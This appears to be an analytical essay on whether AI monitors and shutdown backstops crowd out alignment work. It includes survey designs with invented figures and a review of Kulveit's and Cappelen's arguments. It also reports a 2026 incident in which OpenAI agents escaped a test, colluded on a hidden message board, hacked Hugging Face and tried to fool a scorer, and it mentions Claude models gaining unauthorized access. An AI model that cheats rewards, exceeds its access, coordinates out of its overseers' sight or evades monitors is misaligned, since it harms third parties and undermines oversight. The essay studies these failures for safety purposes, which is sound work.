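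Developers are hard to reach. Dreksler and colleagues offered AI researchers the equivalent of $50, and 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part. At that rate, a two-group equivalence test with a bound of 0.1 would need about 55,000 invitations. A survey of AI researchers may also include few developers. In this one, about 78 percent of participants worked in academia, and only 94 people worked in industry.

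With a few hundred developers, it makes more sense to have each one judge several cases. Suppose each sets budgets for eight imaginary AI projects, four with a working monitor and four without. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.5 and the monitor affects everyone equally, about 200 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.1, compared with 3,140 in the standard design. However, participants will notice that only some projects have a working monitor, and may guess what the study is about. Researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's first case, though with 200 people the comparison would be very imprecise.

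A survey experiment could give legislative staff a choice like those they make at work. Each staffer picks three of six provisions to include in a bill. The six include a duty to test alignment before release and public money for alignment research. Half of the staff first read that another law already requires a shutdown switch. If fewer people in that half than in the other pick the alignment provisions, the switch requirement has crowded those provisions out.

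For funders, the best outcome to measure is how they allocate a real grant. A foundation could promise to give away $50,000 according to the allocation of one randomly chosen participant, so any answer might decide where the money goes. Funders and engineers both have professional reasons to look responsible, so anonymity matters more for them than for the public. Even a perfect sample of engineers would measure only engineers' preferences, which can differ a good deal from their employers' decisions.

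### How the results could mislead

Most of the ways such a study can go wrong leave traces, provided the researchers collect the right data:

- Readers may not absorb the text. In that case, people in the backstop groups will be hardly more likely than the others to recognize a description of the monitor, and a null result means little.
- Readers may understand the text and not believe it. Their estimates of how many failures a developer would stop will barely rise. A null result then reflects distrust of the monitor.
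- Many people may already assume that a backstop exists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts about the statement "We can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". If most respondents agree with it in the earlier survey, the backstop text can't reassure them much further, and any crowding out has already happened.
- Opposite reactions may cancel. If so, answers in the backstop group will spread out more, or people who were worried beforehand will move one way and everyone else the other.
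- Some respondents may guess the purpose and answer to please or to protest. An open question at the end will reveal how many guessed it, and their stated choices may not match their donations.
- A frightening text may make people quit. If more people leave the danger group than the control group, those who remain are no longer comparable.
- News can interfere. A serious AI incident during the survey would change the control group's answers from one day to the next. This is a realistic worry, since the Hugging Face story came out between the two rounds of Engagious focus groups.
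- Researchers can pick the analysis that gives the result they like. A large gap between the raw and adjusted results is a warning sign, and so is a main outcome that differs from the one in the registered plan.

### Reading an invented result

The numbers in this table are made up for an experiment with 1,710 people per group. The assumed standard deviation is 20 points for each share of the budget and 70 cents for the donation. With a bound of 0.1 standard deviations, a change of less than 2 points or 7 cents counts as too small to matter.

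| Average or percentage | Control | Danger | Backstop | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for alignment | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| Budget for monitoring and shutdown | 32.0% | 33.5% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| Budget for new products | 38.0% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 35.0% |
| Would release the model now | 40% | 31% | 45% | 37% |
| Donation to an alignment charity | $0.52 | $0.60 | $0.53 | $0.55 |
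| Failures out of ten a developer would stop | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

A study with only the control and backstop texts would have suggested that backstops don't meaningfully weaken investment in alignment. Alignment's share is 0.4 points higher in the backstop group, with a 90 percent interval from −0.7 to 1.5. The interval lies within the 2-point bounds, so the equivalence test succeeds.

In the danger group, reading about the escaped agent raised alignment's share by 3.0 points, and adding the monitor lowered it by 2.6 points (95 percent interval, 1.3 to 3.9). Monitoring also lost funding, and the money went to new products, so people had not simply moved funds from one kind of safety to another.

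The right baseline depends on what people would have heard without the announcement. If they learn about rogue AI only because a company announces its monitor, the baseline is the control group, and the announcement does not reduce the alignment budget. If the escape is in the news anyway, the baseline is the danger group, and news of the monitor cuts alignment funding by about 8 percent. After a widely reported incident, the danger group is the more realistic baseline.

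People who read about the monitor were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to release a model that had failed some tests (95 percent interval, 2 to 8). This is risk compensation, and it occurred even though the alignment budget held steady.

Adding the test results undid much of this. Alignment's share was 1.9 points higher in the limits group than in the backstop group, and willingness to release was 8 points lower. Donations moved the same way, but by only 2 cents, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that publishing a monitor's failures changes what people recommend, but very little that it changes what they pay for.

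These shifts may all be reasonable. In the earlier worked example, a monitor that really caught seven of ten failures would justify cutting alignment effort by about a quarter, and these readers cut it by far less. The last row is more worrying because the backstop group expected a developer to stop 7.2 of ten failures, slightly more than the monitor caught in tests where no model was trying to hide. If real models do hide, that expectation is too high, and a regulator should worry most about the extra releases it encourages.

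## Checking what developers and other institutions do

Critics of the reassuring surveys think researchers should examine what institutions do instead of what the public thinks. A power company can postpone closing a coal plant because it expects to capture the carbon later, and an AI company can move engineers from alignment to monitoring, without any change in public attitudes. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the dispute over carbon removal and found that researchers' conclusions depend on their approach. In models of future climate policy, removal commonly replaces some emission cuts. Among researchers who study the real world, those who focus on individuals disagree with those who focus on political and economic structures.

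Carton and colleagues favor the structural approach and want a broader view of what counts as evidence of delay. A broader view could reveal things a survey can't, but it also makes mistakes easier, because a critic can link almost any postponed emission cut to some technology promised at the time.

### A history of promised remedies

McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, follow these promises through the climate negotiations since 1992. The early promises were nuclear power and energy efficiency, followed by carbon capture and storage, which would trap up to 90 percent of a fossil power plant's emissions. Models then came to rely on burning plant matter for energy and burying the carbon, and later on machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air. McLaren and Markusson expect solar geoengineering to be next.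 Each technology entered the models as a way to meet targets more cheaply and became indispensable as other action slipped, although little was built at the promised scale.

McLaren and Markusson's best example links a promise to a particular decision. In the years around the 1997 Kyoto summit, carbon capture got little further than research facilities, but the promise that new fossil power plants would be "ready" for it helped developers keep building them. McLaren and Markusson don't think this requires bad faith, since scientists may promise a remedy sincerely and the delay may become visible only in hindsight.

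The rest of the history is weaker evidence because its examples are mainly British and it can't show what governments would have done without the promises. Emission cuts were expensive and unpopular, so they might have stalled anyway, with politicians using a promised technology as an excuse.

Politicians already talk about AI backstops in this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that President Trump said of robots that we "always have something to stop them", but that no single button could shut off a strong AI system running on many computers. Such a remark is a problem only if someone takes less care because of it. The AI equivalent of the capture-ready power plant would be a model that a company releases while relying on a safeguard it hasn't built yet.

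### How much delay carbon removal might cause

*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) estimated how many billions of tonnes of extra carbon could end up in the atmosphere by 2100 because governments and companies count on greenhouse gas removal.

| Source of extra carbon | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal replaces planned emission cuts, then fails | 50 | 156 | 229 |
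| Removal projects cause emissions of their own | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| People skip further cuts because they imagine removal will make up for them | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total (rounded) | 371 | 444 | 545 |

The total equals three to five decades of emissions at the 2020 rate. It would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming under middle estimates of how the climate responds, and up to 1.4 °C if it responds more strongly.

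For the top row, McLaren assumes that 70 percent of planned removal replaces emission cuts. He cites a model of the European Union in which adding plant-based energy with carbon burial shrinks the emission cuts in buildings from 87 to 36 percent, and nearly 90 percent of the removed carbon replaces cuts elsewhere. The row below includes companies that pump captured carbon dioxide into old oil fields to extract more oil.

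McLaren illustrates imagined offsets with volunteers who plant trees to absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organizers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each treat those trees as permission to emit 100 tonnes. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they would allow 400 tonnes of emissions. Something similar could happen with AI if several developers relied on one government emergency team that could handle only one crisis at a time.

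McLaren calls the total a "plausible worst case", and the label fits. For the top row, McLaren assumes that removal delivers nothing all century. The imagined-offsets row counts as at risk every remaining emission cut that costs more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, without evidence that people would skip them all, and it makes up 80 percent of the low total. McLaren also leaves out any reverse moral hazard, such as faster emission cuts by people who dislike the prospect of large-scale removal. If half of the removal worked and people skipped only a quarter of the expensive cuts, the central total would drop to about 203 billion tonnes, or roughly 0.3 °C.

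*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) reports a similar figure from a separate model. Simulated planners who keep expecting large-scale carbon removal in the next decade, and never get it, overshoot their temperature targets by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. In the same model, even a 20 percent chance that removal fails justifies cutting an additional 3 to 17 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. The response is so large because planners can't go back and make the cuts they skipped, and under the stricter target, the simulations produced no way to recover from delay followed by failure. If AI developers would be equally unable to catch up on alignment after a monitor failed, they too should respond strongly to a small chance of failure.

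*Beyond 'doing both'* puts the possible overshoot at 0.3 to 1.5 °C, citing these two studies. Both describe what would happen if planners behaved in certain ways, so the range doesn't show that any have. A Carbon Gap policy brief (2023) notes that much of the literature on mitigation deterrence is still theoretical.

The evidence on what companies do is less alarming. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) examined 89 multinational companies and found no significant difference between the climate strategies of those that bought carbon credits and those that didn't. Carbon credits pay for emission cuts or removal elsewhere. With 89 companies and self-reported data, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The credits may also have been too cheap to affect strategy, since even the five biggest users spent only about 1 percent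 as much on them as on capital investment.

Industry reports go further and claim that buyers of carbon credits cut their own emissions faster. *Offsets discredited. Again* describes a briefing in which two research groups, SOMO and Data Desk, call this link "statistically flawed". A company that cares about the climate may both buy credits and cut its emissions, without one causing the other. Similarly, if an AI company had both a good monitor and a large alignment team, we would learn little about how the monitor affected its investment in alignment.

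### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineering examples show more clearly how confidence in a backstop can lower the demands on the system it backs up. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. MCAS activated when either of two sensors showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, so one faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

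The pilots were the backstop. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board lists what Boeing assumed about them, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- They would readily recognize an unwanted movement.
- They could counter it without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately act to relieve the extra force on the controls.
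- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

Because Boeing trusted the pilots, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so trusting the pilots made these requirements easier for the rest of the system to meet.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly without simulating the sensor fault. A real fault would also shake the control column and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When sensors failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crews faced all of this at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

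The backstop had worked once, on the previous flight of the same Lion Air plane, when a different crew faced the same fault, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. But the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews in the accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, which might have helped pilots tell what was wrong.

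None of this proves that Boeing would have required two sensors to agree if it had trusted pilots less. Investigators study crashes more closely than flights on which pilots rescued a flawed system, so we can't infer from one case how often trust in a backstop reduces primary effort. The case does show that an organization can reduce that effort because of an assumption in a safety assessment, without anyone deciding to care less about safety. In an AI developer's safety case, the corresponding assumption might be that staff will stop a dangerous agent in time.

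### What Anthropic's risk report relies on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's assumptions in some detail and supports its argument about misalignment with three kinds of evidence. First, Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Second, it cites evidence of alignment from earlier models, deliberately hostile training experiments and tests of the current models. Third, it cites mitigations, including monitoring and restrictions on what models can reach.

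Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It judges them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that pervades a model's behavior. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards where alignment has failed most completely, which is a reason not to let monitoring replace alignment work.

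A developer can also misjudge a safeguard for a long time. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect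 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, alignment and backstops contributed little to keeping risk low in mid-2026. That situation can't last if models keep improving. The same blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning scores have reached the top and can no longer show what models can't do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already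 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Once a developer can no longer argue that its models are too weak to be dangerous, it will need better evidence of alignment or more trust in its backstops. If it relies more on monitoring without producing stronger evidence of alignment, that would be one of the clearest public signs that backstops are crowding out investment in alignment.

### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

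OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on staff to respond to an alarm. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the assumption that people under pressure will diagnose a problem quickly. A similar assumption failed on the 737 MAX.

It would also make the detector more important, because a shutdown would happen only if the detector raised an alert. Published tests show that monitoring misses some misbehavior. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI overhauled that system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

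Businesses that use AI agents but don't develop them can also come to rely on a backstop. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working, and promises that the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer who believes this has less reason to ask how well the agent behaves.

### What outsiders could track

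An outsider who wants to know whether a developer is neglecting alignment could follow several indicators:

- Staff: how many people work mainly on alignment, how many work on monitoring and incident response, and whether the company replaces those who leave. A reorganization can change these numbers without changing anybody's work.
- Computing power: how much goes to alignment experiments, monitoring, training and products. OpenAI's 20 percent estimate covers only monitoring.
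- Release conditions: which test results hold up a release, and whether a backstop can excuse a bad one. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so outsiders can compare successive versions for weaker conditions.
- Open alignment defects: harmful tendencies that a developer has described but not fixed, especially where it gives a backstop as the reason for waiting.

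Anthropic has already reported defects of this kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces several incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The problems may have persisted because they are hard to fix, so this record alone doesn't show that the company was relying on its safeguards.

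The number of reported incidents is a poor indicator because it depends on how hard the developer looks. Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

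Much of the relevant information is also secret. Anthropic gave evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. By contrast, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text.

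Even with better access, some risks would be hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether models have merely learned to do well on them.

### Why spending can mislead

A budget that separated alignment from monitoring would help, but less than before, because AI agents now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from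 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

Suppose a company cuts its alignment budget from $50 million to $40 million while agents halve the cost of an experiment. It can run 60 percent more experiments, but anyone tracking the budget would wrongly conclude that primary effort had fallen. The company could also shrink its alignment staff for the same reason.

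High spending can also be misleading, because a company might spend heavily on failures that public benchmarks already measure and neglect the rest. The agents in this study worked on failures that those benchmarks cover, but a backstop matters most for failures that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to check could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe.

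A better measure is how often a model misbehaves with its monitor switched off, on tests the developer didn't train it for. This separates how well the model is aligned from how much misbehavior the monitor catches, since serious incidents can fall because the monitor stops more of them even if the model itself hasn't improved. Models that recognize tests can still distort this measure, as they distort other evaluations.

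### Telling displacement from sensible planning

Even complete figures could support different conclusions about investment in alignment. Suppose a company's computing power doubles from 100 units to 200, while alignment research goes from 10 units to 12 and monitoring from 5 to 20. The company could truthfully say that it uses 20 percent more computing power for alignment research and that safety's share of the total has risen from 15 to 16 percent, while a critic could also truthfully say that alignment's share has fallen from 10 to 6 percent. To establish crowding out, we would need to know how much computing power alignment research would have received without the monitor.

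Comparing alignment work on failures that a monitor covers with work on failures it doesn't would help show whether the monitor displaces that work. If the monitor watches for break-ins but can't recognize subtly bad research, shifting alignment work from preventing break-ins to preventing bad research would be a reasonable division of labor. Less work on both, combined with faster releases, would look like displacement. A decline that began before anyone planned the monitor probably has another cause.

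| What to look at | Displacement | Division of labor | General growth in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work after the backstop arrives | Falls below its earlier trend | Moves to failures the backstop misses | Grows along with backstop work |
| Use of freed staff and computing power | Products or faster releases | Other safety problems | Little is freed |
| Known defects | Stay open from one model to the next | Stay open only where tests show that the backstop covers them | Get fixed sooner |
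| Misbehavior with the monitor off | Stays level or rises | Falls for failures the backstop misses | Falls generally |
| After a test shows the backstop is weak | Releases continue as before | Alignment work rises or releases wait | Both kinds of work rise |

The last row is the most revealing, because a developer that has planned sensibly should change its plans when the catch rate turns out to be lower than expected. In the earlier worked example, a developer should raise its alignment effort by 70 percent if it learns that its monitor catches 50 percent of failures instead of 90 percent. The exact figure depends on the assumed curve, but if the developer doesn't change its effort, that suggests it never based that effort on the catch rate.

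The evidence so far on the leading developers points more to general growth in safety work, at least since the incidents of summer 2026. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, which is the opposite of risk compensation. But they did so just after a scare, when attention to safety was at its highest. A better test will come when training returns to full speed with the new monitors in place, and outsiders can see whether the known alignment defects still delay a release.

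## Judging whether contained failures still lead to repair

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training after a scare. A good backstop prevents scares, so it might also prevent the alignment work that follows them, even if nobody becomes careless.

### Kulveit's argument

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit raised this worry in March 2025, as an objection to research on containing misaligned AI systems. The argument goes roughly like this:

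1. If alignment is going well, containment makes little difference.
2. If alignment is going badly, containment mostly stops small and medium-sized failures. It is less likely to stop the largest ones.
3. Society would have stopped most of those medium-sized failures anyway, because governments and other institutions are hard for a single agent to overpower.
4. The damage would have shown everyone that the danger was real and prompted serious action, including more work on alignment.
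5. A failure that a company stops in-house prompts much less. The company has strong reasons to play it down, and will probably announce that its "safety systems performed as designed".
6. Containment therefore removes useful warnings and leaves a higher chance of catastrophe.

Kulveit called this a guess about what would happen, not an airtight argument. Containment might also take resources from alignment, but Kulveit thought the lost warnings mattered more. In a later comment, Kulveit compared containment to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year ones. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so a fifty-year flood does more damage.

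Whether a backstop reduces harm can depend heavily on step 5, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a developer faces an early failure that does harm of 10, then a later one that does harm of 1,000 unless the developer has repaired the cause. If an uncontained early failure leads to repair half the time, expected harm is 510. A backstop then catches 90 percent of early failures but only 20 percent of later ones. If caught failures lead to repair just 10 percent of the time, expected harm rises to 689. If they lead to repair half the time, it falls to 401. The backstop reduces expected harm as long as caught failures lead to repair at least 35 percent of the time. If the backstop can't stop later failures at all, that threshold rises to 49 percent, almost the rate for uncaught failures.

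### Replies to Kulveit

One commenter who supported containment research replied that caught attempts are evidence of misalignment. It would be surprising if the best way to get such evidence were to stop looking for it. Some failures, such as an AI system quietly sabotaging research inside a company, would never become visible to the public, so only the company could catch them.

Kulveit answered that it matters who has the evidence. A safety team may learn that its model tried to escape, but the public may never hear about it, and Kulveit doubted that any company would shut down over such a discovery. Aviation became safer after crashes made safety a matter of public regulation, instead of leaving each company to decide whether to fix its own problems.

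The two also disagreed about timing. The commenter didn't expect public accidents, especially deadly ones, until AI systems had a plausible chance of taking over, and by then the warning would be too late. Kulveit expected a fairly smooth range of incidents, from small to very large.

Another commenter objected that it seems "naïvely evil" to stand by when one could prevent a serious accident. Kulveit replied that nobody should create warning incidents on purpose, but the commenter saw the argument as advice not to prevent them. Someone also asked Kulveit whether the same reasoning would favor letting anyone download very powerful models, since people would learn from the resulting havoc too.

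These objections are good reasons to keep a backstop, because giving one up means accepting real harm in exchange for a lesson that people may not learn. But the objections don't refute Kulveit's prediction about how companies treat contained failures, which is a factual claim that can be tested against incidents.

### Postponing failure until systems are stronger

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, present a more general argument against safety measures. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls from a greater height. Their argument has four premises:

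- An AI safety failure will happen sooner or later. (One possible definition is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The conclusion is that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would reject. The argument applies to alignment as much as to backstops, since better alignment can also postpone the first failure.

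The argument may not apply to a backstop that gives developers more time for alignment work, but only if that work makes enough progress. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles each year as systems become more powerful. A backstop that delays the first failure by three years then makes it eight times as harmful. The delay reduces expected harm only if alignment work in those years cuts the chance of failure from certainty to below one in eight, which means more than halving it each year on average. This is harder if the developer responds to the backstop by doing less alignment work.

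Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up. They argue that it depends on fallible people and institutions, and that each improvement is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. This objection is strong against a plan to prevent every failure forever, but weaker against one that needs only a few years to solve a particular problem.

The argument is weaker against a backstop that also stops capability from growing. If a developer pauses training while it repairs a model, the first failure may come later without involving a more powerful system, in which case the third premise is false. A monitor that lets training continue doesn't have this advantage. It might even speed up development, because AI that seems safe attracts funding. This point is close to Trammell's model of risk compensation.

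Measures that soften failures instead of preventing them may also make the timing of failures less predictable, which can increase the expected harm. Suppose a failure in year one does 2 units of harm, and the harm doubles every year. A failure in year three then does 8 units, while an even chance of failure in year one or year five does 17 on average, although the average date is the same. But Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed to a cliff that can stop a fall or slow it, and that such measures could be a great idea.

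The focus on the *first* failure is the weakest part of the argument. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen regardless. Letting the village be destroyed could help only if the town became better protected as a result. So the case against preventing small failures again depends on Kulveit's claim that people learn from them.

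### How much research should go to containment

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that containing early AI systems addresses only a small part of the risk. He thought the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe were later, much stronger ones. In his account, early systems cause harm by producing alignment research that looks right but isn't, which persuades a company that it can safely build something stronger. Containment is aimed at systems that deliberately work against their developers, so it doesn't help with flawed research that a system produces without meaning to deceive. Wentworth still considered 2 to 20 percent a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems would scheme successfully.

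Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, called this a reasonable account of containment's limits but a very unconvincing reason to give containment less than, say, 20 percent of safety research effort. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good", though he had not justified a figure in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

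A commenter used made-up numbers to argue that research on both early and later AI systems deserves billions. The commenter assumed that early systems carry a 10 percent risk, that later ones carry a 99 percent risk, and that a billion dollars multiplies the odds of surviving either stage by about 2.7. On these figures, the first billion raises the overall chance of survival from 0.9 to 2.4 percent if spent on the later stage, but only to 0.96 percent if spent on the early one. If the later risk were 20 percent instead, spending on the later stage would raise overall survival only about twice as much as spending on the early one. The right split depends mostly on how the risk is divided between the stages, which nobody has measured.

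Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a position between the two in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. Leike urges developers to "build something that you can actually trust" and supports containment as an extra safeguard in case models are less aligned than they seem. But Leike doesn't think containment justifies running models that developers know to be poorly aligned, because it's hard to tell how large a safety margin it adds.

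Leike also writes that monitors are cheap and have "basically no downside", but this ignores any decline in alignment work that they might cause. OpenAI's 20 percent estimate for the computing cost of monitoring also makes "cheap" debatable.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared information on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

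This is close to the medium-sized failure Kulveit had in mind, with a real victim but no lasting loss of control. It also followed smaller failures OpenAI had handled internally, so we can compare the company's responses.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff found similar behavior after a security alert, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to an OpenAI technical report. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security holes they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

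Step 5 of Kulveit's argument seems to hold here, though OpenAI did not need to downplay anything for this to happen. Staff treated signs of misalignment as a security fault and fixed that. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

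The break-in led to a much larger reaction. OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power for the investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. However, the break-in was not the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

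Monitoring expanded quickly. By late August, OpenAI required it for all training and tests with tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Anthropic said it had built a similar alert tool (Fortune, 2026).

Lawmakers also turned to a backstop. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on July 21, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order dangerous models shut down. Lieu cited the incident as a reason for urgency, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, and Moran had introduced another one on incident reporting the month before, so the sponsors probably already wanted a bill like this and the break-in helped them argue for it.

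### Repair or more backstops?

OpenAI investigated the causes by searching millions of past runs. It identified four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. Some of this behavior had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded it. The seemingly impossible tasks mattered a good deal, since 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

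The company says it is changing its training in response, by rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken and building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. These changes address causes, so they count as repair. But many of the methods were in development well before the incident, so the alarm may mostly have sped up existing work.

There is less evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI reports that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they run with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. That is a good reason to use those protections in internal tests, but it doesn't show whether retraining has changed the models themselves. OpenAI's August account gives no comparable figure for the effect of retraining.

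The diagnosis may also need more work. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. The accounts overlap, but the difference affects which fix would work, since hiding the answers won't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

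The alarm produced both, but the backstops arrived first and have better evidence behind them. Some of that is expected, because installing a monitor is quicker than changing how a model behaves. "It's not something you can solve overnight", said Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in happened even though, according to Chen, the company had been tracking some of the challenges for a very long time.

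OpenAI also became more open about other failures. In September it published six cases and began a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

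This openness counts against Kulveit's expectation that companies will always report near misses blandly. But it came only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. A better counterexample is METR's pilot assessment of four developers, published in May 2026, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes cases in which agents tried to hide what they had done. Companies can evidently disclose contained failures before a disaster forces them to, at least when an outside group writes the report.

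### What one case can show

The incident shows Kulveit was right that a failure without deaths can prompt costly action, and that public accidents can happen well before AI systems are able to take over. The commenter who defended looking for bad behavior also has a point, because OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19. Without that alert, the public might have taken the break-in for another cyberattack and learned nothing about alignment from it.

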